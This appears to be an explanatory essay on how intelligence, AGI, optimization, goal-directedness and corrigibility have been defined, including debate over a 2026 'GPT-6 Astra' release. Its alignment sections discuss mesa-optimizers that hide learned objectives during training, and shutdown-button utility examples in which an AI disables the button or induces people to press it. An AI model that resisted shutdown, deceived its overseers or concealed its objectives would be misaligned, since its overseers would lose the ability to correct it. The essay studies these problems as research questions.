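In *Defining intelligence* (2024), Gignac and Szodorai think earlier definitions put too little weight on novelty. They accept that Legg and Hutter's definition is similar to theirs, but it doesn't require the goals to be new to the agent or specify that intelligence concerns the agent's best possible performance. They find the same gap in Goertzel's definition. They regard learning, the focus of Chollet's definition, as only one part of intelligence, and they think Wang's "adaptation" could result from too many different causes. They define artificial intelligence as an artificial system's "maximal capacity" to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. Their definition of human intelligence replaces the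 algorithms with perceptual and cognitive processes.

By this standard, Gignac and Szodorai found more evidence of achievement and expertise than of intelligence in AI systems, because training can prepare a system for its tests. The worry is reasonable for a model trained on much of the internet. But it also makes the definition hard to apply, since someone has to establish that a task is new to the system, and two examiners may disagree about how different a problem has to be to count as new.

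Some researchers describe AGI by analogy with g, as the common factor in many artificial systems' performance on different tests. But such a factor describes a group of systems, so researchers could find one across a hundred models and still not know whether any particular model was an AGI.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objected that human-level definitions are centered on people and hard to quantify. He called Chollet's definition and Legg and Hutter's "highly subjective" because they treat intelligence as a property of software alone. A program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and on its environment, which includes the people who decide what counts as success, so changing either can make the same program fail. Bennett therefore wanted to measure software, hardware and environment together.

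Bennett considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. This definition doesn't require weighting the tasks, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. For example, a chess program and a translation program can each do something the other can't, so neither is more adaptable. He would call a system an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who has to plan experiments, learn causes and decide when to stop exploring.

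In April 2025, Itoh argued in *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* that researchers first need a method for defining intelligence. Itoh represents the universe as a set of elements and time as a mapping from the set at one moment to the set at the next. In this model, an intelligence is a part of the universe that takes in information or matter, processes it and produces an output. One example is a sea slug's gill-withdrawal reflex.

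The notation is exact, but it starts from an informal definition, which Itoh says has to be chosen. The paper's definition is so broad that a vending machine seems to satisfy it. Anyone who disagrees can put a different definition into the same notation, so the method does not end the dispute. Itoh accepts this and writes that a definition of intelligence in general has limited practical importance compared with definitions of particular kinds.

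In January 2026, Chen wrote that the long debate about how intelligent AI agents are "can finally come to an end". He compared six definitions of intelligence, based on IQ tests, complex problem solving, reward, adaptation, efficient learning and prediction. He thought the one based on prediction was the most promising, but that it could not explain how an agent turns a good prediction into a benefit. His own definition adds this ability, which he calls "gainability". It also distinguishes predictions an agent makes spontaneously from those it makes in reaction to something.

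Three months later, Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposed a formula for any physical system:

intelligence density = log N ÷ C

Here N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, where independent outputs are ones that don't help predict one another, and C is the length in bits of a complete description of the system. Choi wants to separate knowing from memorizing. A multiplication table with 100 entries of 7 bits each has a density of log₂ 100 ÷ 700, or about 0.01, and its density falls as the table grows. A short program for multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its density rises without limit. Choi says such a system "knows" multiplication.

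This captures a difference that Legg and Hutter's formula misses, but it also gives odd results. A single logic gate, with two outputs and a description of about 4 bits, has a density of 0.25, which is higher than the multiplication table's. If a 1,000-bit multiplication program can give 2^5,000 independent answers, its density is 5. A language model whose weights take up a trillion bits would need 2^(5 trillion) independent outputs to match it. Choi says density is always relative to a particular domain, such as arithmetic or chess. The two programs then don't need to be ranked, but we also can't use the formula to determine which has more general intelligence.

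These proposals fail the second check for progress, because none has led researchers to abandon an earlier definition. They do engage with earlier work, and examples can show how the definitions differ. A table of prepared answers can be highly intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition, has almost no intelligence under Choi's, and has none under Gignac and Szodorai's if it contains only answers to familiar problems. But the example does not count against any of the definitions, because nobody had agreed beforehand on how intelligent such a table should be considered.

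Legg and Hutter published their 2007 collection partly to argue that many definitions of intelligence say the same thing in different words, but some later writers use it as evidence of disagreement, which Legg and Hutter did not intend. Gignac and Szodorai cite it to show how many definitions there are, and warn that such disagreement can hold a science back. Itoh cites the figure of over seventy definitions to show that the question of how to define intelligence remains unresolved. Both papers then offer another definition. Bennett instead argues with Legg and Hutter's formula, and Choi mentions them only in passing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites the collection but deliberately does not add to it.

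### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and said people might eventually see it as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

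Five days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with 400,000 more on the way, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. He had made the first before Astra came out, citing the popularity of AI agents.

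The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, observed that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, though it noted that none is generally accepted.

Astra's results varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a computer-use test, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI had also just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company said a more capable unreleased model had produced the proof and Astra had then helped formalize and verify it. The AGI Society warned against crediting one system with what another had done. A company's systems may together cover a wide range of abilities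 without any one of them being general.

Other tests on the Society's list require quite different abilities. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, requires a machine with a body, because the machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed ten varied tasks, with success at eight or more to be taken as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited these tasks again in response to Huang. Unlike Huang's announcement, their proposal at least defined success in advance.

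The definitions conflict on whether Astra is an AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have to call it one, since they said the same of much weaker models in 2023. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Astra's 41.4% on a test of automation does not show that. On DeepMind's levels, the answer depends on a list of tasks that nobody has agreed on. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the only definition with a numerical score, but their website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

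Even people who had worked on AGI for decades disagreed. Musser reports that Goertzel had used Astra and found that it only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thought a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and would learn more than people do from reading far less.

### Why better systems did not settle the question

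Hanna and Bender, writing a year before Astra, attribute the range of definitions to the interests of the people who propose them. They argue that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the companies that say they are building it, or appeal to believers in fringe ideologies. They also think the vagueness lets executives promise that AGI will solve problems such as climate change while avoiding responsibility for what they do now.

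This explanation fits the contract with Microsoft and Huang's two announcements well. It is less helpful for Gignac and Szodorai, Itoh or Chen, who had no obvious commercial reason to prefer their definitions, or for the psychologists of 1986. Interests can also conflict. If Microsoft's rights ended at AGI, OpenAI had a reason to want a low threshold and Microsoft a high one.

A definition may be good even if its author profits from it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which outsiders have reason to check whatever its technical merits. It proposes asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who decides whether a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify that decision, and who may change the definition later. These are sensible questions about any term in a contract or law,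 but answering them won't establish what general intelligence is.

A more charitable explanation is that a term can seem clear from far away and become vague only when we get close. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* compares AGI to a trip to New York. "Let's go to New York" is useful in another country but not in Times Square, where people need to know which street or theater. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in June 2026 using a road trip. *Ord Clouds* describes a climber who sees a cloud clearly from the valley but only a thickening haze on the way up. On this view, the arguments about Astra are a sign of progress.

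This explains why almost nobody argued about whether a chess computer of the 1990s was an AGI. But disagreement is weak evidence that AGI is near, since psychologists disagreed just as much about intelligence in 1921, before computers existed. Some current disagreements would also remain even if machines improved. Bach objects to how much a system has to read and compute. A machine that did every job in the world but had to read the whole internet first would still not meet his standard, though it would be far past any boundary OpenAI's charter might set.

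The division between realists and pluralists that Oldenburg and colleagues describe handles such cases better. Realists think of intelligence as a single capacity, so when larger models do better on many tests, they see the models approaching general intelligence, while pluralists see them getting better at those tests. Because both sides accept the results, another benchmark score will not change either's mind.

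If pluralists are right, asking whether Astra is an AGI is like asking whether a city is "generally large" without saying whether we mean its area, population or economy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* likewise says that Morris, Hendrycks and Chollet have measured three different quantities, rather than made three estimates of the same one. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart similarly find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions.

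Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has its own difficulty. If every way of coping with an environment counts as a kind of intelligence, any species that has survived is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Realists can also say that an ant and a person finding their way home are solving the same problem by different methods. Pluralists reply that only an outside observer would say the two have the same problem.

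Evidence from AI systems gives realists some support. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that many different abilities of AI systems rise with the amount of computing used in training. This resembles the positive manifold in people, and we would not expect it if the abilities were unrelated. But a model trained with more computing has usually also seen more examples of almost everything, so its scores could rise together without a single capacity behind them, as the scores did in Thomson's dice experiment.

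## Alignment researchers define optimization, goal-directedness and corrigibility, 2008–2021

People can work on making an AI system safe without deciding whether it is an AGI, but they need to know what it is steering toward, if anything, and whether it will let people correct it. From 2008, alignment researchers proposed definitions of optimization, goal-directedness and corrigibility to make these questions precise. They tested one another's definitions on examples much more carefully than the psychologists of 1921 had, but by 2021 they had not agreed on a definition of any of the three.

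### Concepts before solutions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called this kind of work "deconfusion". Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described it in *2018 Update* as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and he thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were equally confused. By twenty, he was no longer confused, even though he was not as good a mathematician as they were, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since 1700.

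Soares thought researchers needed better concepts before they could solve alignment. He expected advanced AI to be an enormously powerful optimizer that people would have to aim very precisely, but he had to be careful not to talk nonsense when explaining what he meant by "optimization" and "aiming". He also warned that people could build AGI without understanding these ideas. Evolution selected for reproduction without any model of the process, and it produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Similarly, training an AI system to be good at one thing might produce a system that aims at another.

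Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. The chess computer Deep Blue reasons only about a chessboard, so nobody expects it to take over the world, however much computing power it has. But Soares wrote that nobody yet knew how to say precisely what reasoning about the real world means, and that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". A definition would have to cover hunter-gatherers who believed that spirits lived in the forest, because they were reasoning about the real world even though much of what they believed was wrong.

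MIRI hoped its work would help indirectly, by clearing up enough confusion that AI developers could see the alignment problem clearly before they built AGI. Soares compared this to the history of electromagnetism. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations that other scientists could use.

It is hard to tell early on whether such research is succeeding. Soares acknowledged that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default, partly because they might help people build more capable AI. Outsiders could therefore not adopt or criticize any definitions in those private results.

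Soares offered one piece of evidence that confusion can clear up. He wrote that conversations about AI risk had improved since 1998, when even serious thinkers raised objections such as "isn't intelligence an incoherent concept" and "we could just unplug it". If he is right, the improvement happened without an agreed definition of intelligence, which suggests that people can become less confused about a subject even while definitions of its central term keep multiplying.

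Other researchers soon used the word "deconfusion" more broadly. In *Deconfusion* (2021), Abram Demski gives it a narrow sense, for MIRI's branch of alignment research, and a broad one that applies to any subject. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher trained in theoretical computer science, argued in 2021 that deconfusion always serves some application, even if only curiosity, and that the application determines which version of a vague idea is worth making exact. Carnap had similarly allowed different replacements for the same everyday concept. Shimi's condition also lets people test a definition by asking whether it helps with its application. Almost any definition can satisfy curiosity, so the test is demanding only if the application is specific.

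### Yudkowsky's bits

A decade before MIRI's statement, its co-founder proposed a way to measure optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of possible outcomes from best to worst. He then asks how small a target the system hit:

optimization power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the best one happens, the optimization power is 10 bits. If the third best happens, the optimization power is log₂(1,024 ÷ 3), or about 8.4 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one that happened, so an outcome in the best millionth corresponds to about 20 bits.

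The score depends on what would have been likely without optimization. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room within half a degree of 20°C. If every temperature from 0 to 40°C was equally likely without the thermostat, it has hit one-fortieth of the range, which is 5.3 bits. If the range without the thermostat was only 15 to 25°C, the score is 3.3 bits. Somebody has to choose these probabilities, as with the reference machine for universal intelligence.

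Yudkowsky added that a high score makes something an optimizer only if no better description leaves optimization out. A coin that lands heads 30 times in a row scores 30 bits if we rank outcomes by the number of heads, but it is simpler to say that the coin always lands heads. The idea of optimization is useful when we can predict the result but not the steps, as when we expect a chess champion to win without knowing which moves they will make.

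This condition makes optimization depend partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepted that a powerful enough mind might predict human brains as it would the moving parts of a machine, without ever needing to think of people as having aims.

One reader also objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts, so a program that finds a good design in ten tries scores the same as one that needs a million. Another pointed out that an improbably good result can be evidence against an optimizer. If any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits suggests that none was at work, even though a result that good happens by chance only once in 1,024 times.

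In 2012, a discussion called *How to measure optimisation power* began with the question of whether there was a fully defined measure that people agreed on. One participant thought Yudkowsky's measure was of little practical use and preferred Legg's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, a computable approximation of universal intelligence. Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimization power, which he measured in bits. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of it as success in a wide range of environments.

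### Looking inside the system

Daniel Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), criticized the idea that a system optimizes something if there would be much less of it without the system. A bottle would hold far less water without its cap, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. Filan admitted that this does not refute Yudkowsky's full definition, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than "an optimizer".

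Filan's other example was his liver. It seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance, even though the balance is much higher than it would be if he had no liver, since he would die and stop earning money. A liver is also too complicated to dismiss with a simple mechanical description.

Filan thought a better definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system, because someone might train an AI system without realizing that it had become an optimizer. It would be useful to find this out by inspecting the system's code instead of running it.

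*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The paper used the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without running any such search, to show that behavior alone does not make something an optimizer.

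Hubinger and colleagues wanted the definition so they could describe a particular risk. A training program searches for neural network settings that score well on an objective the programmers chose. Sometimes the resulting network may also conduct a search, using an objective of its own. They call the training program the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer. The two objectives can differ even if the network does perfectly in training.

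Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, an agent that learned to go to red things will skillfully go to the wrong place. The researchers named the problem of making the learned objective match the training objective "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers want.

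These terms let researchers state a worry that is hard to express in Yudkowsky's bits, which measure how well a system achieves a given objective, not where that objective is stored. However, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have the coherent but unsafe objectives that concerned them.

A week or so earlier, Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) had distinguished two processes that people call optimization. A selection process can compare many options before choosing one, whereas a control process has to act well as events unfold. A chess program does both, since it considers many possible moves before making one that counts in the game. Demski suggested that a guided missile may do only the second, tracking its target with a simple model of the world and calculating its course from a formula. Such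 a missile conducts no search and has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, although most people would say its goal is to hit the target.

*What does optimization mean again*, a follow-up post from July 2019, described a continuum between selection and control and added another category, direct solution. In the discussion, one participant thought that Yudkowsky's measure still basically made sense, but that its underlying picture of optimization as random search did not.

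### Flint's return to a target

In 2020 Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as a whole physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting conditions, which he called the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target conditions, and still does so after a disturbance. He proposed using this definition instead of asking which part of the world is the optimizer.

A computer calculating the square root of 2 is a simple optimizing system. It can start from any positive number *x* and repeatedly replace it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. From 1, this gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. If somebody then changes the stored number to 3, the sequence continues 1.8333, 1.4621, 1.4150 and returns to 1.4142. Billiard balls moving around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

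Flint also considered a tree an optimizing system, since it keeps growing toward its full size if someone cuts off a branch, and may regrow from a stump. The tree isn't divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Flint answered Filan's question about the liver similarly, saying that a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, but that asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether a car's fuel pump does the driving.

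Some optimizing systems withstand more kinds of disturbance than others. A ball will roll to the bottom of a valley from many positions, but a fence can stop it. A robot that is there to put the ball at the bottom may be able to lift it over the fence. Adding the robot also creates new weaknesses, because a tiny change to its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

### Four objects under three definitions

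The table applies the three definitions to four objects. Flint himself gave the answers under his definition for the bottle cap and the ball, and Hubinger and colleagues gave the answer under theirs for the cap. Most of the other answers come from applying the definitions as written.

| Object | Yudkowsky: hits a small target, with no better description | Hubinger and colleagues: searches internally using an explicit objective | Flint: reaches a small target despite disturbances |
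|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No, because gravity is a simpler explanation | No | Yes, weakly |
| Bottle cap | No, because it is simply a rigid lid | No | No, because spilled water does not return |
| Thermostat | Probably not, because a one-line rule predicts what it does | No | Yes, together with the heater and the room |
| Chess program | Yes, for an observer who can't predict its moves | Yes | Yes, if it reliably beats its opponent |

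Flint's definition disagrees with the other two about the ball and the thermostat. Yudkowsky's definition and Hubinger and colleagues' agree on all four objects but disagree about some other chess programs. A program that searches through thousands of moves and always loses is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it has negligible optimization power under Yudkowsky's because it hits no small target. An enormous table of prepared winning moves does no searching, so it is not an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It is one under Yudkowsky's, because "it will win" is a much shorter description than the table itself. Flint's definition agrees with Yudkowsky's in both cases.

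These definitions do well on the first check for progress, because it is easy to find cases where they conflict. Hubinger and colleagues built on Filan's bottle cap example, and Flint explained how his account differed from Yudkowsky's and tested it on both of Filan's examples. But nobody merged the three definitions or gave one up. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that to his knowledge nobody had found a definition based on a system's workings that avoided his counterexamples. *Defining optimization*, an undated page by researchers who consider this a core problem, reports that there is no accepted formal definition and that people feel they "know it when they see it".

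The choice of definition affects arguments about risk. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, tried restating the main ones using Flint's definition. He could argue that AI systems will become better at achieving a result despite disturbances, possibly including attempts to switch them off. But he could not find a good way to express outer alignment, or the idea that an AI is *trying* to do what its users want, because Flint's definition deliberately leaves out what happens inside the system. Shah considered the loss of "trying" a drawback, but saw the definition's independence from internal search as an advantage.

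One reviewer of Flint's essay thought it left out learning. An agent that learns can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, an ability that Legg and Hutter's formula requires. A study of "optimization risks" in Flint's sense would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming as well as dangerous AI, although they need very different solutions.

### When does a system have a goal?

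The word "optimization" covers balls and trees, so some researchers preferred to ask how goal-directed a system is. Shah had started this discussion with a series of posts that questioned whether advanced AI must pursue goals. He did not define goal-directedness, but he pointed out a pitfall in defining it.

Economists often represent a goal by a utility function, but every object maximizes some utility function. A rock, for example, maximizes the function that assigns 1 to exactly what the rock does and 0 to everything else. Hubinger and colleagues made the same point about the bottle cap, which perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The claim that a system maximizes utility is therefore uninformative unless we limit which utility functions count as goals.

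The philosopher Daniel Dennett had developed a different approach long before this debate. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we calculate its behavior from its parts and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we suppose it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. Dennett called something an intentional system if this last method predicts its behavior well.

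Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance to thermostats. But a thermostat's "goal" is very abstract, because the same device could regulate the speed of a car or the water level in a tub. A more complicated system would notice such a change and respond differently. Dennett also didn't specify how much better the stance's predictions have to be, or how much effort they can take. This matters because people adopt the stance very easily. Some users of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that mostly turned their statements into questions, quickly became attached to it.

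In 2018, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned the idea into a calculation. They compared two kinds of explanation for an object's path through a small simulated world. The object could be a "device", which follows a rule that turns its history into actions, or an "agent", which chooses actions to achieve a goal. They calculated how well each kind explains the path, favoring simpler explanations, and then used Bayes' theorem to find the probability that the object is an agent.

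For example, suppose both kinds of explanation start out equally likely. An object moves around several walls and stops at a particular square. The agent explanations together give this path a probability of 1/50, and the device explanations 1/1,000. The probability that the object is an agent is then 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.001), or about 95%. For an object that runs in circles, the figures might be 1/2,000 for agents and 1/20 for devices, which gives about 1%.

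In experiments, Orseau and colleagues' method classified objects moving in circles as devices and objects that went straight to a particular place as agents, which matches most people's intuitions. The method also avoids Shah's trap, because a goal that describes every detail of a rock's behavior is no simpler than a mechanical description of the rock. But the classification depends on how the examiner measures simplicity, a choice Legg already knew from his work on universal intelligence.

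*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* treats this approach as behavioral and contrasts it with asking how a system represents a goal internally and uses it. The two approaches can give different answers, as they do for optimization. Dennett counts a thermostat as an intentional system, although it doesn't plan. An AI system that hides its real objective during training may look harmless, so a behavioral test could easily give the wrong answer.

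### The 2021 review and its five tests

In 2021 Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what people had written about goal-directedness and extracted five tests for a definition:

- It should not count every utility function as a goal.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the more its goal should help us predict its behavior, compared with a mechanical explanation.
- More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their surroundings change.
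- They should consider consequences further in the future.
- They should pursue their goals more efficiently, though they need only a minimal ability to achieve them.

The last test allows for a poor chess player, who wants to win as much as a champion does. The test about the distant future came almost entirely from alignment researchers. Neuroscientists who study the difference between goals and habits don't require long-term planning, so they consider a rat goal-directed if it presses a lever because it wants food.

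Shimi, Campolo and Collman then applied the tests to several proposals. They found that the intentional stance did fairly well but was too informal. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had listed six traits, including planning, flexibility and self-awareness. His list also did well, but it was better at explaining how goal-directedness might arise than at predicting what a goal-directed system would do. They favored two proposals. One restates Dennett's idea by calling a system goal-directed if the most efficient way to describe its behavior is as maximizing a utility function.

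The other is a formula by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. In simplified form, it measures how much longer a program has to be than a description of the goal it achieves:

goal-directed intelligence = length of the shortest program that does at least as well − length of the goal and starting beliefs

Suppose a goal and its accompanying beliefs take 50 bits to describe, and the shortest program that achieves the goal as well as the agent does takes 350 bits. The agent then scores 300. For the rock's made-to-order utility function, describing the goal takes about as many bits as describing the rock's behavior, so the score is about zero. This neatly avoids the problem Shah raised. But the lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, so they depend on the choice of programming language and no program can calculate them in general. The formula also does not cover the distant future.

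The review compared definitions and tried to partly merge them. It also found that neither goal-directedness nor optimization fully includes the other. A thermostat can be an intentional system without conducting a search, while a tree meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system but fails most of the five tests. An agent that pursues a goal incompetently may pass several of the tests but not meet Flint's definition, because it never reaches its target.

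But the reviewers did not discuss an older theory that addresses many of the same questions. Tugby, a philosopher at Durham University, describes a "cybernetic" theory of goals that became popular in the twentieth century. Its proponents tried to define goal-directedness by how systems behave, probably including how they would behave in other circumstances. Philosophers struggled to find a version that avoided circularity, triviality and counterexamples. Shah's rock, Filan's liver and Flint's disturbances raise similar difficulties, so alignment researchers may have been repeating some of this earlier work.

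Shah wanted a definition that would help in understanding AI risk, and he doubted that the resulting one would help much. A commenter on the review similarly objected that researchers should look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and that if there isn't one, the arguments are wrong. Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to prove that no such definition exists. He preferred to make the common idea precise and then check whether the arguments still worked.

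### Starting from the applications

In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021), Shimi admitted that he had been wrong to define goal-directedness from intuitions alone. Because he had ignored its applications, he had gone off on tangents with no way to check whether they were relevant. He listed four uses for the concept, each of which limits how it can be defined.

First, any system that could develop goals useful for achieving almost anything else, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, should count as highly goal-directed. Second, a good definition should cover systems that are merely competent. Theorists tend to study perfect players, but even the best Go programs are not perfect. Third, the problems that Hubinger and colleagues described should affect every goal-directed system, including those that don't search. Fourth, an AI that does whatever its user would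 approve of should be less goal-directed than one that simply maximizes something. Shimi shared that intuition but had not found a convincing way to explain it.

These requirements can conflict. Suppose a programmer writes a planning program by hand and gives it a badly chosen goal. The program might try to acquire resources, so the concept has to include it. But nobody trained the program, so it can't have the gap between a training objective and a learned one that Hubinger and colleagues warned about, and the concept has to exclude it. Shimi could avoid this conflict by applying the requirement about learned objectives only to trained systems. He would still have to check whether one concept can meet all four requirements.

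Later researchers continued to look for measures, including MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

### Two meanings of corrigibility

A system that pursues a goal competently has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it usually can't achieve the goal afterwards. In 2015 Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. They listed four conditions. The system should:

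1. tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or shut it down;
2. not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
3. repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the damage;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even if it modifies itself or builds other systems.

They then tried to write a utility function that would produce such behavior in a simple setting with one shutdown button. Suppose an AI gets 100 points if it finishes its work and 10 if it shuts down after someone presses the button. If there is a 50% chance of a press, leaving the button alone earns the AI 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10, or 55 points on average. Disabling it earns 100, so the AI will disable it. Raising the reward for shutting down to 200 doesn't solve the problem, because the AI will then try to get someone to press the button.

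Armstrong had proposed giving the AI just enough extra points for a shutdown to make it indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. With 90 extra points, it gets 100 either way and gains nothing by interfering. But the AI won't repair a broken button if it would lose even one point by doing so, because 99 is less than 100. It also has no reason to make sure any new systems it builds obey the button. The proposal therefore fails the third and fourth conditions. Soares and his colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements, even for this small problem.

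Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used "corrigible" much more broadly in 2017. For him, a corrigible AI helps people find out whether they have built the right AI and fix their mistakes. It also keeps them informed, helps them make better decisions, and leaves them in effective control of their resources and of the AI itself.

Christiano argued that an AI that tries to do what its users want will tend to be corrigible, because most users want to stay in control. He also thought corrigibility could be self-correcting, because a roughly corrigible AI will help people notice and repair its faults. If so, developers may only need to get close enough at the start. This argument depends on the AI's early faults being ones that it will help to reveal. An AI that is wrong about what its users want might, while trying to help, leave them less able to correct it.

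The two accounts can disagree about the same AI. Suppose the operator of a surgical robot presses the shutdown button by accident, and the robot takes ten seconds to close an artery before it stops. The 2015 conditions seem to require the robot to tolerate an immediate shutdown, which it did not do. But it arguably acted corrigibly in Christiano's sense, if its operator would have wanted those ten seconds and remains in control.

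Christiano knew about the earlier work and deliberately widened "corrigibility" to cover both a short list of conditions and a general disposition to help people stay in control. Carnap had done the opposite for probability by separating two meanings of the word. Neither account of corrigibility replaced the other. In 2018, Soares still listed corrigibility among MIRI's contributions, as an early statement of an unsolved problem.

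### The case for several concepts

It may be reasonable that no single definition has won, since different risks call for different concepts. An engineer about to release a trained network may need to know whether it contains an objective that the training data did not reveal, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition is designed for that. Someone else may worry that many narrow AI services and companies will together keep pushing the economy in a harmful direction, whatever anyone does to stop them. Flint's definition is more useful there, because such a collection may not store a single objective anywhere. Dennett's stance may be enough for predicting what an unfamiliar system will do next.

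Shimi's insistence that a definition have an application supports this view. If a definition's purpose determines what it should include, we should expect a term used for several purposes to have several definitions. Researchers could then judge each definition by how well it serves its purpose.

Using "optimizer" for all of these senses can lead to false conclusions. Someone might observe that a capable AI system keeps reaching a certain result despite disturbances, and call it an optimizer in Flint's sense. They might then infer that it has an explicit objective, which follows only in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and conclude that it will protect this objective from change. The same reasoning would show that a tree, which is also an optimizer in Flint's sense, has an explicit objective. Carnap found this kind of mistake in arguments that used "confirm" in two senses. In debates about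 AI risk, the mistake could make a weak argument look strong or lead people to reject a good one.

Hubinger and colleagues avoided some of this trouble by inventing new terms. They hoped "mesa-optimizer" would replace "optimization daemon", which they thought misled people into thinking of the systems as human. Flint's commenters and Shimi used the new terms, although Shimi reported constant complaints that they were confusing.

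### Shimi's warning about neat formulas

Shimi also warned in 2021 against moving too quickly from a vague idea to mathematics. A researcher tired of arguing about words writes down a rough formula and proves theorems about it. The theorems are real and proving them feels like progress, but the formula may not match the intended idea, and the researcher may be too relieved to check. Shimi said he had done this himself with goal-directedness.

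He had also seen researchers judge definitions by the wrong standards, such as the elegance and generality that mathematicians admire. An elegant definition that leaves out an important part of the concept is worse for deconfusion than a clumsy one that includes it. He thought most useful formalizations needed only basic mathematics, such as graphs and probabilities, and worried that newcomers would waste time learning much more.

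Kosoy's formula illustrates the risk. It is exact and handles Shah's trap well, but someone who studied only the formula could easily forget about long-term planning. Most alignment researchers considered long-term planning essential, and the formula can't show whether they were right.

Shimi still encouraged people trained in philosophy or social science to try more formalization. As a safeguard, the researcher John Wentworth suggested working out a concept separately for several uses, as different from each other as possible, before trying to unify the results. He compared this to finding a point on a map by taking bearings from different places, and did not expect to get a good definition from fewer than three uses.

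## Alignment concepts are measured and disputed, 2022–2026

By 2021, alignment researchers were good at finding examples where their definitions gave different results, but most of the examples were imaginary or came from small simulations. Over the next five years, some researchers proved theorems connecting the definitions, and others tested language models for properties such as goal-directedness. Critics objected that the terms were misleading, and that "alignment" had come to mean several things that can conflict.

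### Three definitions of safe shutdown

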